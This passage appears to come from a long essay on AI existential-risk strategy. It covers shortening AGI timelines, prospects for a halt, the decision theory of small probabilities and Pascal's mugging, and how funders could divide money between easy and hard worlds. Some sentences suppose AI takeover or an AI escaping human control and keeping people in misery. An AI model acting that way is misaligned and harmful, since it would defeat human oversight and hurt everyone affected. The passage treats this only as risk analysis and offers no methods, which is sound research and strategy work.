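By November the time available looked shorter. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) took a METR report on how far Anthropic had automated its AI research as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. Christiano gave a one in three chance that AI capable of overthrowing a government would exist within a year without a slowdown. In his lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. He thinks developers should probably slow down now,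 until they have the security and oversight to stop later, when stopping matters most. This is a smaller demand than MIRI's, but Christiano, whose alignment work Yudkowsky thought hopeless in 2022, now agrees with him that researchers need more time.

The chance of a halt in any given year can rise while the chance of a halt before AGI falls, because less time is left. In autumn 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. If governments had a 3% chance of agreeing to a halt each year, they had a 24% chance of doing so in that time. If the yearly chance has since risen to 10% but only two years are left, the overall chance is now 19%. The events of 2026 are good evidence that the yearly chance has risen. Whether the overall chance has risen depends mainly on how much time is left, and people disagree about that. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi considers superintelligence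 in 2027 a realistic possibility but thinks some people are overreacting. He recommends plans that don't need more time than that and still work if there turns out to be more.

### Persuading companies and persuading governments

What happened in 2026 is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2022 prediction that Facebook would go ahead even if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped. Meta, formerly Facebook, released a new model within weeks of OpenAI's pause, and so did Google, which owns DeepMind. Unlike a voluntary pause, a law would also bind companies behind the leaders. MIRI has changed its mind about governments rather than companies. Until about 2023, it thought an enforceable international agreement would be so difficult that it had more hope in alignment, even though alignment had made little progress.

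*Today might be my last birthday* describes the same change in another writer who fears extinction. The writer once paid little attention to governments because they didn't seem sane enough to intervene, but now thinks that some officials will listen to scientists, and that the United States, alone or with China, could use the many bottlenecks in the AI supply chain to stop the race.

A pause by one company might still help to bring about a wider one. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies to Scott Alexander's argument against such pauses. Irving imagines OpenAI or Anthropic stopping its research into more capable AI, as the company itself defines it, and moving the staff to alignment and products. The company would start training again if nobody else paused, which limits what it could lose and so partly answers Yudkowsky's point about Facebook. Irving doubts that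 it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

Jurkovic thinks that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that will produce results too late. He wants them to press AI companies for a pause within six to twelve months, or lobby California for a law or an executive order. He would turn to Congress and the Trump administration if there were an incident roughly ten times as severe as the July break-in. He wants technical researchers to work inside the companies as independent assessors, measuring how fast AI is improving and how much of its development is done by AI itself. He would keep some people on alignment in case no pause comes.

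This is sensible advice for someone who is fairly sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2028. Someone less sure has more reason to keep working on verification and on the text of an agreement, which may take years. Jurkovic's assessors would be useful in either case, because a government can't enforce a limit on AI development until it can tell how fast development is going.

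## Whether a small chance is worth working for

A researcher who works on a treaty campaign or a lie detector gives up other things she could do for people who are alive now. If she thinks humanity has a 1% chance of surviving AI, she needs to know roughly how much her work changes that chance before she can say whether it is worth her career.

### How much effort changes the chance

Suppose a year of work multiplies humanity's odds of survival by 1 + *k*, where *k* is 0.1 if the odds improve by a tenth. If the chance of survival was *p*, the odds were *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying these odds by 1 + *k* and converting back gives a new chance of *p*(1 + *k*)/(1 + *kp*), an increase of *kp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *kp*). When *k* is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the increase is very nearly *kp*(1 − *p*).

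If a given amount of work adds a fixed amount to the log odds of survival, its effect on the chance of survival is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the slope of the logistic curve. That effect is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. For example, one bit, which doubles the odds, raises a 50% chance to 67% but a 1% chance only to about 2%. The rule is symmetrical, so a year's work adds as little for someone who gives humanity a 99% chance as for someone who gives it 1%, although people usually bring up the rule only to discourage pessimists.

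Not all work fits this model. If several things must all go right, a campaign that raises the chance of one of them from 30% to 60% doubles humanity's chance of survival, however unlikely the others are. When the chance of survival is small, this is almost the same as doubling the odds, or adding one bit. When it is large, the gain is bigger than the rule predicts, though a step's chance can't be doubled if it is already above 50%.

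Other work adds percentage points directly to humanity's chance of survival. Suppose a project has a chance *q* of saving humanity by itself, regardless of how other projects turn out. It makes the difference only when everything else fails, so if humanity's chance without it is *p*, it adds *q*(1 − *p*), which grows as *p* falls. The table compares the three kinds of work using illustrative figures.

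| Humanity's chance before | Gain from improving the odds by a tenth | Gain from making one necessary step a tenth likelier | Gain from a separate route with a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 points | 5.0 points | 0.25 points |
| 10% | 0.89 points | 1.0 point | 0.45 points |
| 1% | 0.099 points | 0.10 points | 0.50 points |
| 0.1% | 0.010 points | 0.010 points | 0.50 points |

At even odds, the separate route is worth about a tenth as much as the general improvement. At 1% it is worth five times as much, and at 0.1% fifty times. This gives pessimists a good reason to prefer unusual projects, besides the taste for brilliant research that Karnofsky suspected. But separate routes are rare. Researchers still need enough time to finish a new alignment method, and a company still has to use it. If those steps are the most likely to fail, the method belongs in the third column of the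 table rather than the last.

### Giving up on what can't be saved

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue about an insecure drone company, an investor pleads that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable to people in poor countries. The expert answers that hard work doesn't add ten percentage points when the odds are a million to one against, and that at some point people have to triage their efforts and "give up on what can't be salvaged".

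Her tactful advice might improve those odds fivefold, adding about four chances in a million. If the same odds applied to the survival of eight billion people, the advice would save about 32,000 expected lives, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in the chance of saving them. This figure is an average, since the advice would almost certainly change nothing but would have a very small chance of saving everyone.

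*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of one young child for every $3,710 donated. At that rate, saving 32,000 children would cost about $119 million. The time an expert spends on a few conversations with a stubborn executive is worth far less than that, so on this reckoning the conversations would be an excellent use of it.

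The investor's refusal still makes sense in the dialogue because far fewer people depend on the drones. If a secure drone service would help ten million people, raising its chance of success by four in a million would help 40 people in expectation. She can also put her money into another project. Raising a project's chance of success from 15% to 30% would add 37,500 times as much probability as the tactful advice would.

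The expert suggests backing a different drone company, run by someone a real security specialist vouches for, but she isn't optimistic about that either. She expects a secure system to take at least two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less, and she doubts that the investor could recognise the right person to lead it. She also agrees that the world would be better off without the existing company, because a spectacular failure could put customers off such drones for years.

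In April 2022, Yudkowsky told people to keep trying to raise humanity's chance of survival, which he rounded to 0%. The obvious explanation for the change is that humanity, unlike the investor's company, has no substitute. His earlier advice still applies to choosing between projects, though. A researcher working on an alignment scheme with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against should leave it if she could do as much for a treaty with odds of 1,000 to 1 against. MIRI did something like this when it gave up its main research programme and later turned to politics.

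Although there is no other humanity to save, a researcher who leaves AI safety could work on malaria or the treatment of animals, where projects have a fair chance of success. The case for staying has to rest on how much is at stake and on her work having some real effect on the outcome.

### Other uses for the same effort

Suppose a year of her work costs $200,000. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, the same money would save about 54 children. To match that in expected lives, she would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by 54 in eight billion, or about one in 150 million. If that chance is now 1%, raising it by less than a millionth of its current value would be enough.

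A bar this low should make her a little suspicious. Almost any plausible project clears it on paper, but nobody can tell whether a year's work has improved or worsened humanity's odds by a millionth. The calculation is useful for ruling out the idea that 1% is obviously too low to bother with, but not for identifying which projects are good.

Her pessimism also affects what the alternatives are worth. If she expects AI to kill nearly everyone in ten years, a child she saves from malaria this year will probably get ten more years of life instead of sixty. Bed nets are then worth perhaps a sixth of what other people think. Relieving pain this year is worth as much as ever, because the benefit arrives before the catastrophe. So a pessimist who gives up on AI safety has a reason to prefer causes that help soon over ones that take decades, such as basic medical research.

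She could also keep working on AI but try to make failure less bad. An AI that escapes human control might keep people alive in misery or create other beings that suffer. Some work might make these outcomes less likely without making survival more likely. Such work matters only if alignment fails, so its expected effect is proportional to the chance of failure, 1 − *p*.

Suppose that one failure in a hundred would lead to suffering on a huge scale, and that a project could reduce this share by a tenth. If humanity has a 1% chance of survival, the project lowers the chance of such suffering by 0.099 percentage points, and ordinary safety work that improves the odds of survival by a tenth raises the chance of survival by about the same amount. If the chance of survival is 50%, the project lowers the chance of such suffering by only 0.05 points, while the safety work raises the chance of survival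 by 2.4 points. A researcher whose estimate of humanity's chance of survival falls from 50% to 1% should therefore value the project almost fifty times as much, relative to ordinary safety work.

That conclusion depends on what would happen if safety efforts failed. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, which would leave little suffering to prevent afterwards. The conclusion also depends on how one weighs avoiding a horrifying future against securing a good one, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on all the probabilities.

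### What survival is worth

Counting only the eight billion people alive today leaves out everyone who might live later. Many people who work on existential risk think that later generations are the main thing at stake, and that even a small reduction in the risk is therefore astronomically valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that it is usually a mistake to think that reducing the risk is more valuable when the risk is higher.

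His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, that the risk of extinction, *r*, is the same in every century, and that nothing has any value after extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Multiplying the value of each century by the chance that humanity survives through it, then adding the results, gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as a single century that humanity survives, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand times as much.

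If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. Multiplying *fr* by *v*/*r* gives *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are therefore both worth half the value of a century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more danger this century, but the expected future it protects is correspondingly shorter.

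Thorstad then tries assumptions that should help the pessimist. If people can remove a fixed number of percentage points, rather than a fixed fraction, high risk makes their work less valuable. If later centuries are better than this one, pessimism lowers the value of that work even more. When a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20%, and fifty times as much if it is 0.2%. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century gains only five-ninths of a century's value if the risk is 20%.

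However, removing the same fraction of the risk takes more effort when the risk is high. Halving a 2% risk takes about one bit, but halving a 99% risk takes 6.7. If a researcher puts this century's risk at 99%, one bit removes only about a hundredth of it, which is worth about a hundredth of a century in the constant-risk model. At even odds, one bit removes a third of the risk and is worth a third of a century. So the independence from *r* shouldn't reassure her if she measures her work in bits.

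The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk may fall later. Humanity has to get through the first arrival of AI far more capable than people only once, and later centuries could be much safer if it does. Suppose the risk is 99% this century and 0.1% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about a thousand more. One bit therefore adds nearly ten expected centuries, roughly a thousand times as much as when the risk stays at 99%.

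Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk would still have astronomical value in such a "time of perils", as long as the period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk is 20% per century during the period and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She has a 64% chance of surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, and should do a great deal to improve her odds. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has left.

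He doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists say the risk is high because of new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. He finds hopes that humanity will become wiser or more united either vague or too weak. For instance, if a country with 5% of the world's people joined a single world government, safety would become at most twenty times more important to whoever was deciding, and the pessimist needs a much larger change.

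But Thorstad sets aside, for lack of space, the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting a single capable authority in charge of the other risks. For someone who mainly fears AI, this is the most relevant argument. It works better for people who hope for an aligned superintelligence than for people who hope for a halt, because a halt leaves the danger in place until somebody finds a way to end it. A halt with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century.

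Thorstad's result challenges only astronomical claims about the value of reducing risk. His example of an action that might be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty is cutting this century's risk by a trillionth. Even in his least favourable model, one bit gains a hundredth of a century of human life when the risk is 99%, and that is still worth more than most people could achieve in any other career.

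### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small chance by a large enough stake can justify very strange choices. Nick Bostrom made this point in 2009 with a story called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward so big that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

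In Wilkinson's moral version, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that the donation makes this happen could be one in 10^100. Under expected value theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, the research is still the better choice.

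Fanaticism, the general view behind such verdicts, holds that for any sure good and any chance above zero, however tiny, there is some finite good so large that the chance of it is better than the sure good. Wilkinson finds this as counterintuitive as most people do, but he defends it because he thinks rejecting it leads to worse conclusions.

One of his arguments, from Nick Beckstead, starts with trades that almost anyone would accept. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving enormously more lives seems better still. If each step is an improvement, then after enough steps, a vast reward with almost no chance of success is better than saving one life for certain.

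Beckstead and Teruji Thomas tell a story with the same structure in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of giving a hundred years, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

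They show that every theory about such choices must have at least one of three unpleasant features. It can be reckless and accept all the trades. It can be timid and refuse one of them, however large the reward, even though the chance falls only slightly. Or it can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Timidity has strange consequences. A common form of timidity is to say that value has an upper limit, so extra good lives count for less and less as the total approaches it. But then the importance of helping people here depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty can't be trivial just because things once went well in remote galaxies. Wilkinson similarly objects that a timid donor might need to research ancient Egypt before choosing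 a charity.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option. Beckstead and Thomas are more cautious, because recklessness has serious faults too. It ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite reward, however certain, and it conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another.

They also point out that the same problem arises for suffering. A timid person would sometimes accept vastly more suffering to avoid a slightly higher chance of a much smaller amount. They think their arguments against timidity are especially strong here, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. A researcher who refuses long shots at a wonderful future may therefore find it harder to refuse long shots at preventing a terrible one.

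The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers another response to Beckstead and Thomas. His *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) argues that people can set the theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they managed without it for most of history. This is an appealing answer to the mugger, but a researcher who accepts it still has to decide whether eight billion lives are enough to make the theory unreliable. That would be odd, since governments routinely compare policies affecting millions.

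### Ignoring very small chances

Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that people who always follow expected value will, in some situations, very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. He also argues from the fact that people live only once. Someone can reliably gain from a gamble with a good average result by repeating it often enough, but a researcher whose work has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding each year has only about a one in 25,000 chance of ever succeeding in a forty-year career.

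Wilkinson thinks this view is reasonable for choices about one's own life but weaker for moral choices, because many people make moral choices, and if they all follow expected value, even the long shots will sometimes pay off. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that people should consider each decision as part of a whole series. He thinks nearly everyone would want the option with the highest expected value to be chosen every time in that series.

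These replies are less reassuring for AI than for charity in general. If ten thousand donors each back an independent project with a one in ten thousand chance, at least one will probably succeed. AI safety researchers are all working toward the same outcome. If humanity's chance of survival is 1% with all their work included, there is a 99% chance that their combined work fails to save humanity, however many of them there are. A movement trying to prevent one catastrophe can't expect its results to average out as they would for somebody who spread her efforts over many causes.

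Monton's rule is to ignore tiny probabilities, but a person who hopes for ten years of happy life could live them in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and she can't ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extremely good and extremely bad ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule, including this one, either allows fanatical choices again or makes people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

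Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a more modest case for rounding down, based on the limits of evidence. It points out that people rarely have evidence precise enough to give a definite probability for something very unlikely, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability to zero. This seems much easier to accept than a rule that would ignore a well-measured chance of one in a billion, and it emphasises how the probability was estimated.

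### Whether a 1% chance counts as very small

Gregory Lewis suggests in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that people shouldn't worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or higher, because they routinely take precautions against risks that small and consider this prudent.

His best example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Any single rehearsal is very unlikely to prevent a crash, yet nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Similarly, astronomers look for asteroids big enough to destroy humanity, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

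A researcher should compare Lewis's threshold of one in a million with the chance that her own work makes the difference, rather than with humanity's chance of survival. A 1% chance of survival is ten thousand times above the threshold, and even 0.1% is a thousand times above it, but one person's contribution is much smaller. Suppose a thousand people together double humanity's chance of survival and contribute equally. If the chance started at 1%, each adds about one in 100,000. If it started at 0.1%, each adds about one in a million, right on the threshold. If it started at one in a million, as for the drone company, each adds about one in a billion.

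The worry about Pascal's mugging therefore doesn't apply to someone who gives humanity a 1% chance and has a thousand useful colleagues. It is a serious worry for someone who gives humanity one chance in a million, unless she can count the whole group's effort as one choice. Lewis would let her consider this. He notes that any rule for ignoring small risks has trouble with actions that people repeat or share, such as looking both ways before crossing a road. Failing to look one time adds perhaps eight chances in a million of an injury, but a lot of people would be hurt if they failed to look every day for life, or if a whole population did. He suggests that a risk deserves attention if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

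Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. He founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and in 2026 asked the mathematician Timothy Gowers to advise it. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good than better mathematics. But Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

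The figure of eight million assumes that 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means one thousandth of a 10% risk, the reduction would save about 800,000 expected lives, which is still a great many. On the percentage-point reading, if a thousand mathematicians shared the achievement equally, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, worth 8,000 expected lives. Working for that chance is not fanatical by Lewis's standard.

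How hard it would be to raise humanity's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point depends on the starting chance. If one bit is a doubling of the odds, going from 50% to 50.1% takes less than a hundredth of a bit. Going from 1% to 1.1% takes about a seventh of a bit, some 24 times as much, and going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes a full bit. If work adds bits at a steady rate, then Gowers, who isn't sure how worried he ought to be, has a better reason to help Tsimerman than a committed pessimist does.

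The example depends on an assumption about how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. One reader of Lewis's post proposed that a probability is suspicious more because it lacks good evidence than because it is small. A one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction by tracking asteroids could deserve to be taken at face value if it came from sound statistics, whereas an invented number could be wrong by a factor of many thousands. Lewis agreed that the quality of the evidence matters, but preferred to lower the estimate when the evidence is weak and then use the lower figure as normal.

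We can apply his method to the researcher who thinks her career adds one chance in 100,000. If she lowers this a hundredfold because she can't really support it, her career is still worth 800 expected lives. For comparison with the earlier figure, suppose the career lasts forty years at $200,000 a year, money that would save about 2,160 children if spent on bed nets. The career in AI safety then looks worse, unless she also counts future generations or thinks that AI will soon cut the children's lives short. Without the reduction, it is worth 80,000 expected lives and looks far better. She could reasonably make the reduction or leave it out, so her decision depends more on how well she can support her estimate than on any theory of fanaticism.

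She also has to be confident that her work helps more than it harms, which becomes harder as the chance of success shrinks. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* observes that people can reason fairly well about chances of one in 100, or even one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves about chances of one in a billion. It also recalls an old objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God, that there might be a God who punishes believers. A project with one chance in a billion of saving the world may well have two chances in a billion of helping to end it, and nobody could tell. For a lie detector with one chance in 10,000 of success, she can at least say which company would use it, which deception it would catch and what would happen if it gave false reassurance, and then check whether she is right.

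## How funders could divide money between easy and hard worlds

A researcher has to decide which view of alignment's difficulty to act on, because she can't devote her whole career to both a lie detector and a treaty. A funder with $100 million can pay for both, and has to decide how much money to put behind each view. The first million dollars in a small field usually does more good than the hundredth, because sensible funders pick the best people and projects first.

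A funder who cares only about whether humanity survives should put all its money into the best project until an extra dollar would do more elsewhere, and only then spread its money. Investors spread their money to avoid losing all of it at once, but that reason doesn't apply to this funder, because there is only one outcome and nothing to average.

### An optimistic model and a pessimistic one

Suppose a funder gives 80% credence (degree of belief) to a model in which humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and 20% to one in which it has a 60% chance. The first is close to Yudkowsky's view, and the second is much more hopeful than the "more than 10%" that Karnofsky defended. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 12.8%.

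Suppose a grant would improve the odds of survival by 1% under either model. By the p(1 − p) rule, it adds about 0.24 percentage points to the chance of survival if the optimistic model is right and 0.0099 points if the pessimistic model is right. Weighting these gains by the funder's credence in each model gives 0.048 and 0.0079 points. About 86% of the grant's value therefore comes from the optimistic model, even though the funder thinks that model is probably wrong.

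The table changes one assumption at a time. The last row replaces the general improvement in the odds with a separate route to survival.

| What changes | Share of the grant's value from the optimistic model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| Pessimistic model gives 0.1% instead of 1% | 98% |
| Pessimistic model gives 10% | 40% |
| Optimistic model gives 98% instead of 60% | 33% |
| Credence in the optimistic model is 4% instead of 20% | 50% |
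| Grant adds ten times as much to log odds if the pessimistic model is right | 38% |
| Grant buys a separate route with a 0.5% chance of working | 9% |

Nobody can tell whether the pessimistic model should give 1% or 0.1%, but the choice makes little difference. Whether it gives 1% or 10% matters a lot. The two models contribute equally when the pessimistic one gives about 6.4%, which many people would also call very low.

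The optimistic model also matters less if it puts the chance of success very high. At 98%, humanity needs little help, so the funder should pay more attention to the hard world, even though its grants do little there. Some work is also useful mainly in the hard world. A funder who accepts the 86% figure can still fund a long shot, provided it doesn't depend on the things the pessimist expects to fail.

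### Crowded fields and neglected ones

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a way to estimate how quickly returns fall as spending grows. His method is for problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they don't know even roughly, such as building an economical fusion reactor. In his model, a problem is solved when total spending reaches some threshold, and spending less achieves nothing. If the threshold could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, he thinks a reasonable approximation is that every doubling of total spending is equally likely to reach it.

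If *x* is the lowest plausible threshold and *y* the highest, the chance of success once people have spent *z* in total is log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*). If the threshold is between $10 million and $10 billion, raising total spending from $10 million to $20 million has a 10% chance of solving the problem, and so does raising it from $5 billion to $10 billion. An extra million dollars adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success when the total is $20 million, but only 0.007 points when it is $2 billion.

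Those figures are what someone should expect before any work begins. If people have already spent $2 billion without success, they know the threshold is higher than that, and the next $1 million has about a 0.03% chance of reaching it. If they have spent only $20 million in a similar field without success, the next $1 million has about a 0.8% chance. The next $1 million is still more likely to succeed in the neglected field, but by a factor of about 25 instead of 100.

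Cotton-Barratt points out that some problems may be impossible, and that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of the difficulty, in which case solving the other parts helps very little. Yudkowsky believes roughly the latter about alignment. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt extended the model from single problems to whole research fields, which are closer to what funders choose between.

His rule can be combined with the two models. Suppose refining today's training methods helps only if the optimistic model is right, and looking for a completely new approach helps only if the pessimistic one is. If each doubling of spending on either kind of work adds the same small number of bits in the world where it helps, the best division is again 86% for refining current methods and 14% for seeking a new approach.

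This division is best for all funders' money combined, so a funder has to check what others are spending before using it. If other funders spend $95 million on current methods and $5 million on new approaches, the next dollar does about three times as much good on new approaches, and a newcomer with $10 million should spend all of it there. If they spend $80 million and $20 million, a newcomer with the same beliefs should spend all $10 million on current methods.

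### Which project to try first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies the order in which to try uncertain projects. In its example, a company looking for a cheaper way to make a product could develop two technologies but would use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7.

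The company should start with omega, even though alpha looks better in every way. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, which is still available if omega fails. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

Weitzman's general rule assigns each project a "reservation price", which is the reward in hand at which a searcher would be indifferent between stopping and trying the project. If a project costs *c* and has a chance *p* of winning a prize *R*, its reservation price is *R* − *c*/*p*, ignoring interest. The searcher tries the project with the highest reservation price first, and stops once she has a reward bigger than the reservation price of every project left. A project that is unlikely to succeed can therefore come first if its prize is very large.

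Weitzman's rule favors long shots in AI safety less than it seems to. If every project has the same prize, the rule means starting with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. When the prize is humanity's survival, a project with a 1% chance for $1 million should come before one with a 20% chance for $40 million, but only because it costs so much less. The size of the prize matters when projects would achieve different things, for example if one would raise humanity's chance of survival to 60% and another only to 3%. Even then, getting the order right may not gain much, as in Weitzman's example, where it gained less than 1%.

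The rule also assumes that the searcher can try the next project after one fails, which might not be true if an AI project speeds up a dangerous race. Weitzman covers this kind of case with the example of a gold-mining machine that may break down permanently at any mine. The owner should dig first where there is the most gold for each percentage point of risk to the machine, and a funder could rank dangerous projects the same way.

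Weitzman warns that his rule doesn't allow for deadlines, for working on several projects at once, or for projects whose prospects are linked. A funder of AI safety faces all three. If the company in his example needed a result within two periods, it wouldn't have time to try one technology after the other. It would do best to start omega immediately and alpha one period later, so that both finish on time. This plan is worth 57.3, compared with 55.5 for alpha alone.

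*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models links between projects. Someone tries one approach after another to a problem that could be easy or hard. When an approach fails, she can't tell whether she chose badly or whether any approach would have taken longer. Her best strategy is therefore to alternate between new ideas and old ones, whereas if she knew how hard the problem was, she would never go back to an approach she had dropped.

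For example, suppose a funder gives up on a method of reading AI systems' intentions after two unsuccessful years, and five other methods then fail. The later failures suggest that the problem takes everybody a long time to solve, so the two unsuccessful years are weaker evidence against the first method than they seemed, and that method may be worth another try. It would therefore help the funder to have abandoned research written up properly. However, in Wu's model everybody recognises success when it comes, but in practice a funder may not be able to tell whether an alignment method has worked.

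Wu also considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve the problem. Both want a quick success, but the entrepreneur stays too long with each idea and tries fewer new ones than would be best. Under the best contract for the investor, the investor sometimes tolerates early failure or even rewards it. A grant-maker could similarly promise a research team another year's funding if it drops an idea that isn't working.

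### Slow projects when AGI seems near

TsviBT thinks funders have got the balance badly wrong. Several have told him that they won't support reprogenetics, his preferred way of making future people smarter, because AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. He argues in his *FAQ* that even if they are right about AGI, they are making a collective mistake, because each funder sensibly picks the field that seems most important but nobody checks how much funding that field already gets. He says this information isn't written down in any one place, or even in any small set of places.

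He asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working on speeding up human intelligence amplification. If the fields are equally important and the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there, the 3rd person adds about a thousand times as much value as the 3,000th. A funder who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive too early for amplification to help should divide the 3rd person's value by ten, which still makes it about a hundred times that of the 3,000th.

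The number of people is probably the weakest part of this comparison. TsviBT says reprogenetics relies on statistical genetics, stem cell biology and reproductive medicine, which all progress without his help. A new recruit joins thousands of scientists in those fields, although few of them are trying to amplify intelligence. "AI safety" is also a very broad label, so someone could be the third person working on a neglected part of it. In *New cause area*, TsviBT sympathises with the objection that other people already fund the good science, but he thinks parts of reprogenetics could use much more money.

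Neglect alone is also not enough to make a grant worthwhile. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes a common method that multiplies three factors: the importance of a problem, how much of it a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and how neglected it is. Three people working on a problem may be too few to achieve anything, and a fourth would then add almost nothing, however neglected the problem is.

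TsviBT is surely right that "AGI is probably coming soon" is too vague a reason to refuse to fund a long project. If a funder thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years, a 20-year project has a 10% chance of finishing in time. If the funder puts AGI's chance at 40% instead, the project has a 60% chance of finishing in time and is worth six times as much.

The best argument for the funders comes from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). If AI arrives early, only the people working now can help, whereas if it arrives late, many more people will have had time to work on making it safe, probably with more money. Each extra hour of work adds less as work accumulates, so an hour aimed at early AI may be worth more even if early AI is less likely. People can also see more clearly what would help if AI arrives early. Cotton-Barratt told the Future of Life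 Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, that "we have more leverage over the near-term scenarios", according to *Optimizing AI Safety Research*.

He used his colleagues' estimates to compare AI arriving within 20 years (early AI) with AI arriving in the 50 years after that (late AI). Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI, and that late AI would receive ten times as much safety work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI.

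Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work later, so a 1% increase in a field now leaves it 1% bigger permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each field has already received, and his colleagues thought late AI had received three times as much as early AI. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late AI came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early AI. His colleagues' estimates varied so much that using one person's figures instead of another's could reverse the answer.

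Those estimates are more than ten years old. Suppose a funder thinks early AI is now four times as likely as late AI. With the other figures unchanged, work aimed at early AI comes out ahead under both models, by a factor of 60 in the first and 12 in the second. But the other figures have probably changed too. If people have by now done ten times as much work aimed at early AI as at late AI, the second model gives 4 × 0.1, or 0.4, and slow projects are ahead again. So TsviBT and the funders disagree partly about how much work of each kind people have already done, which somebody could measure.

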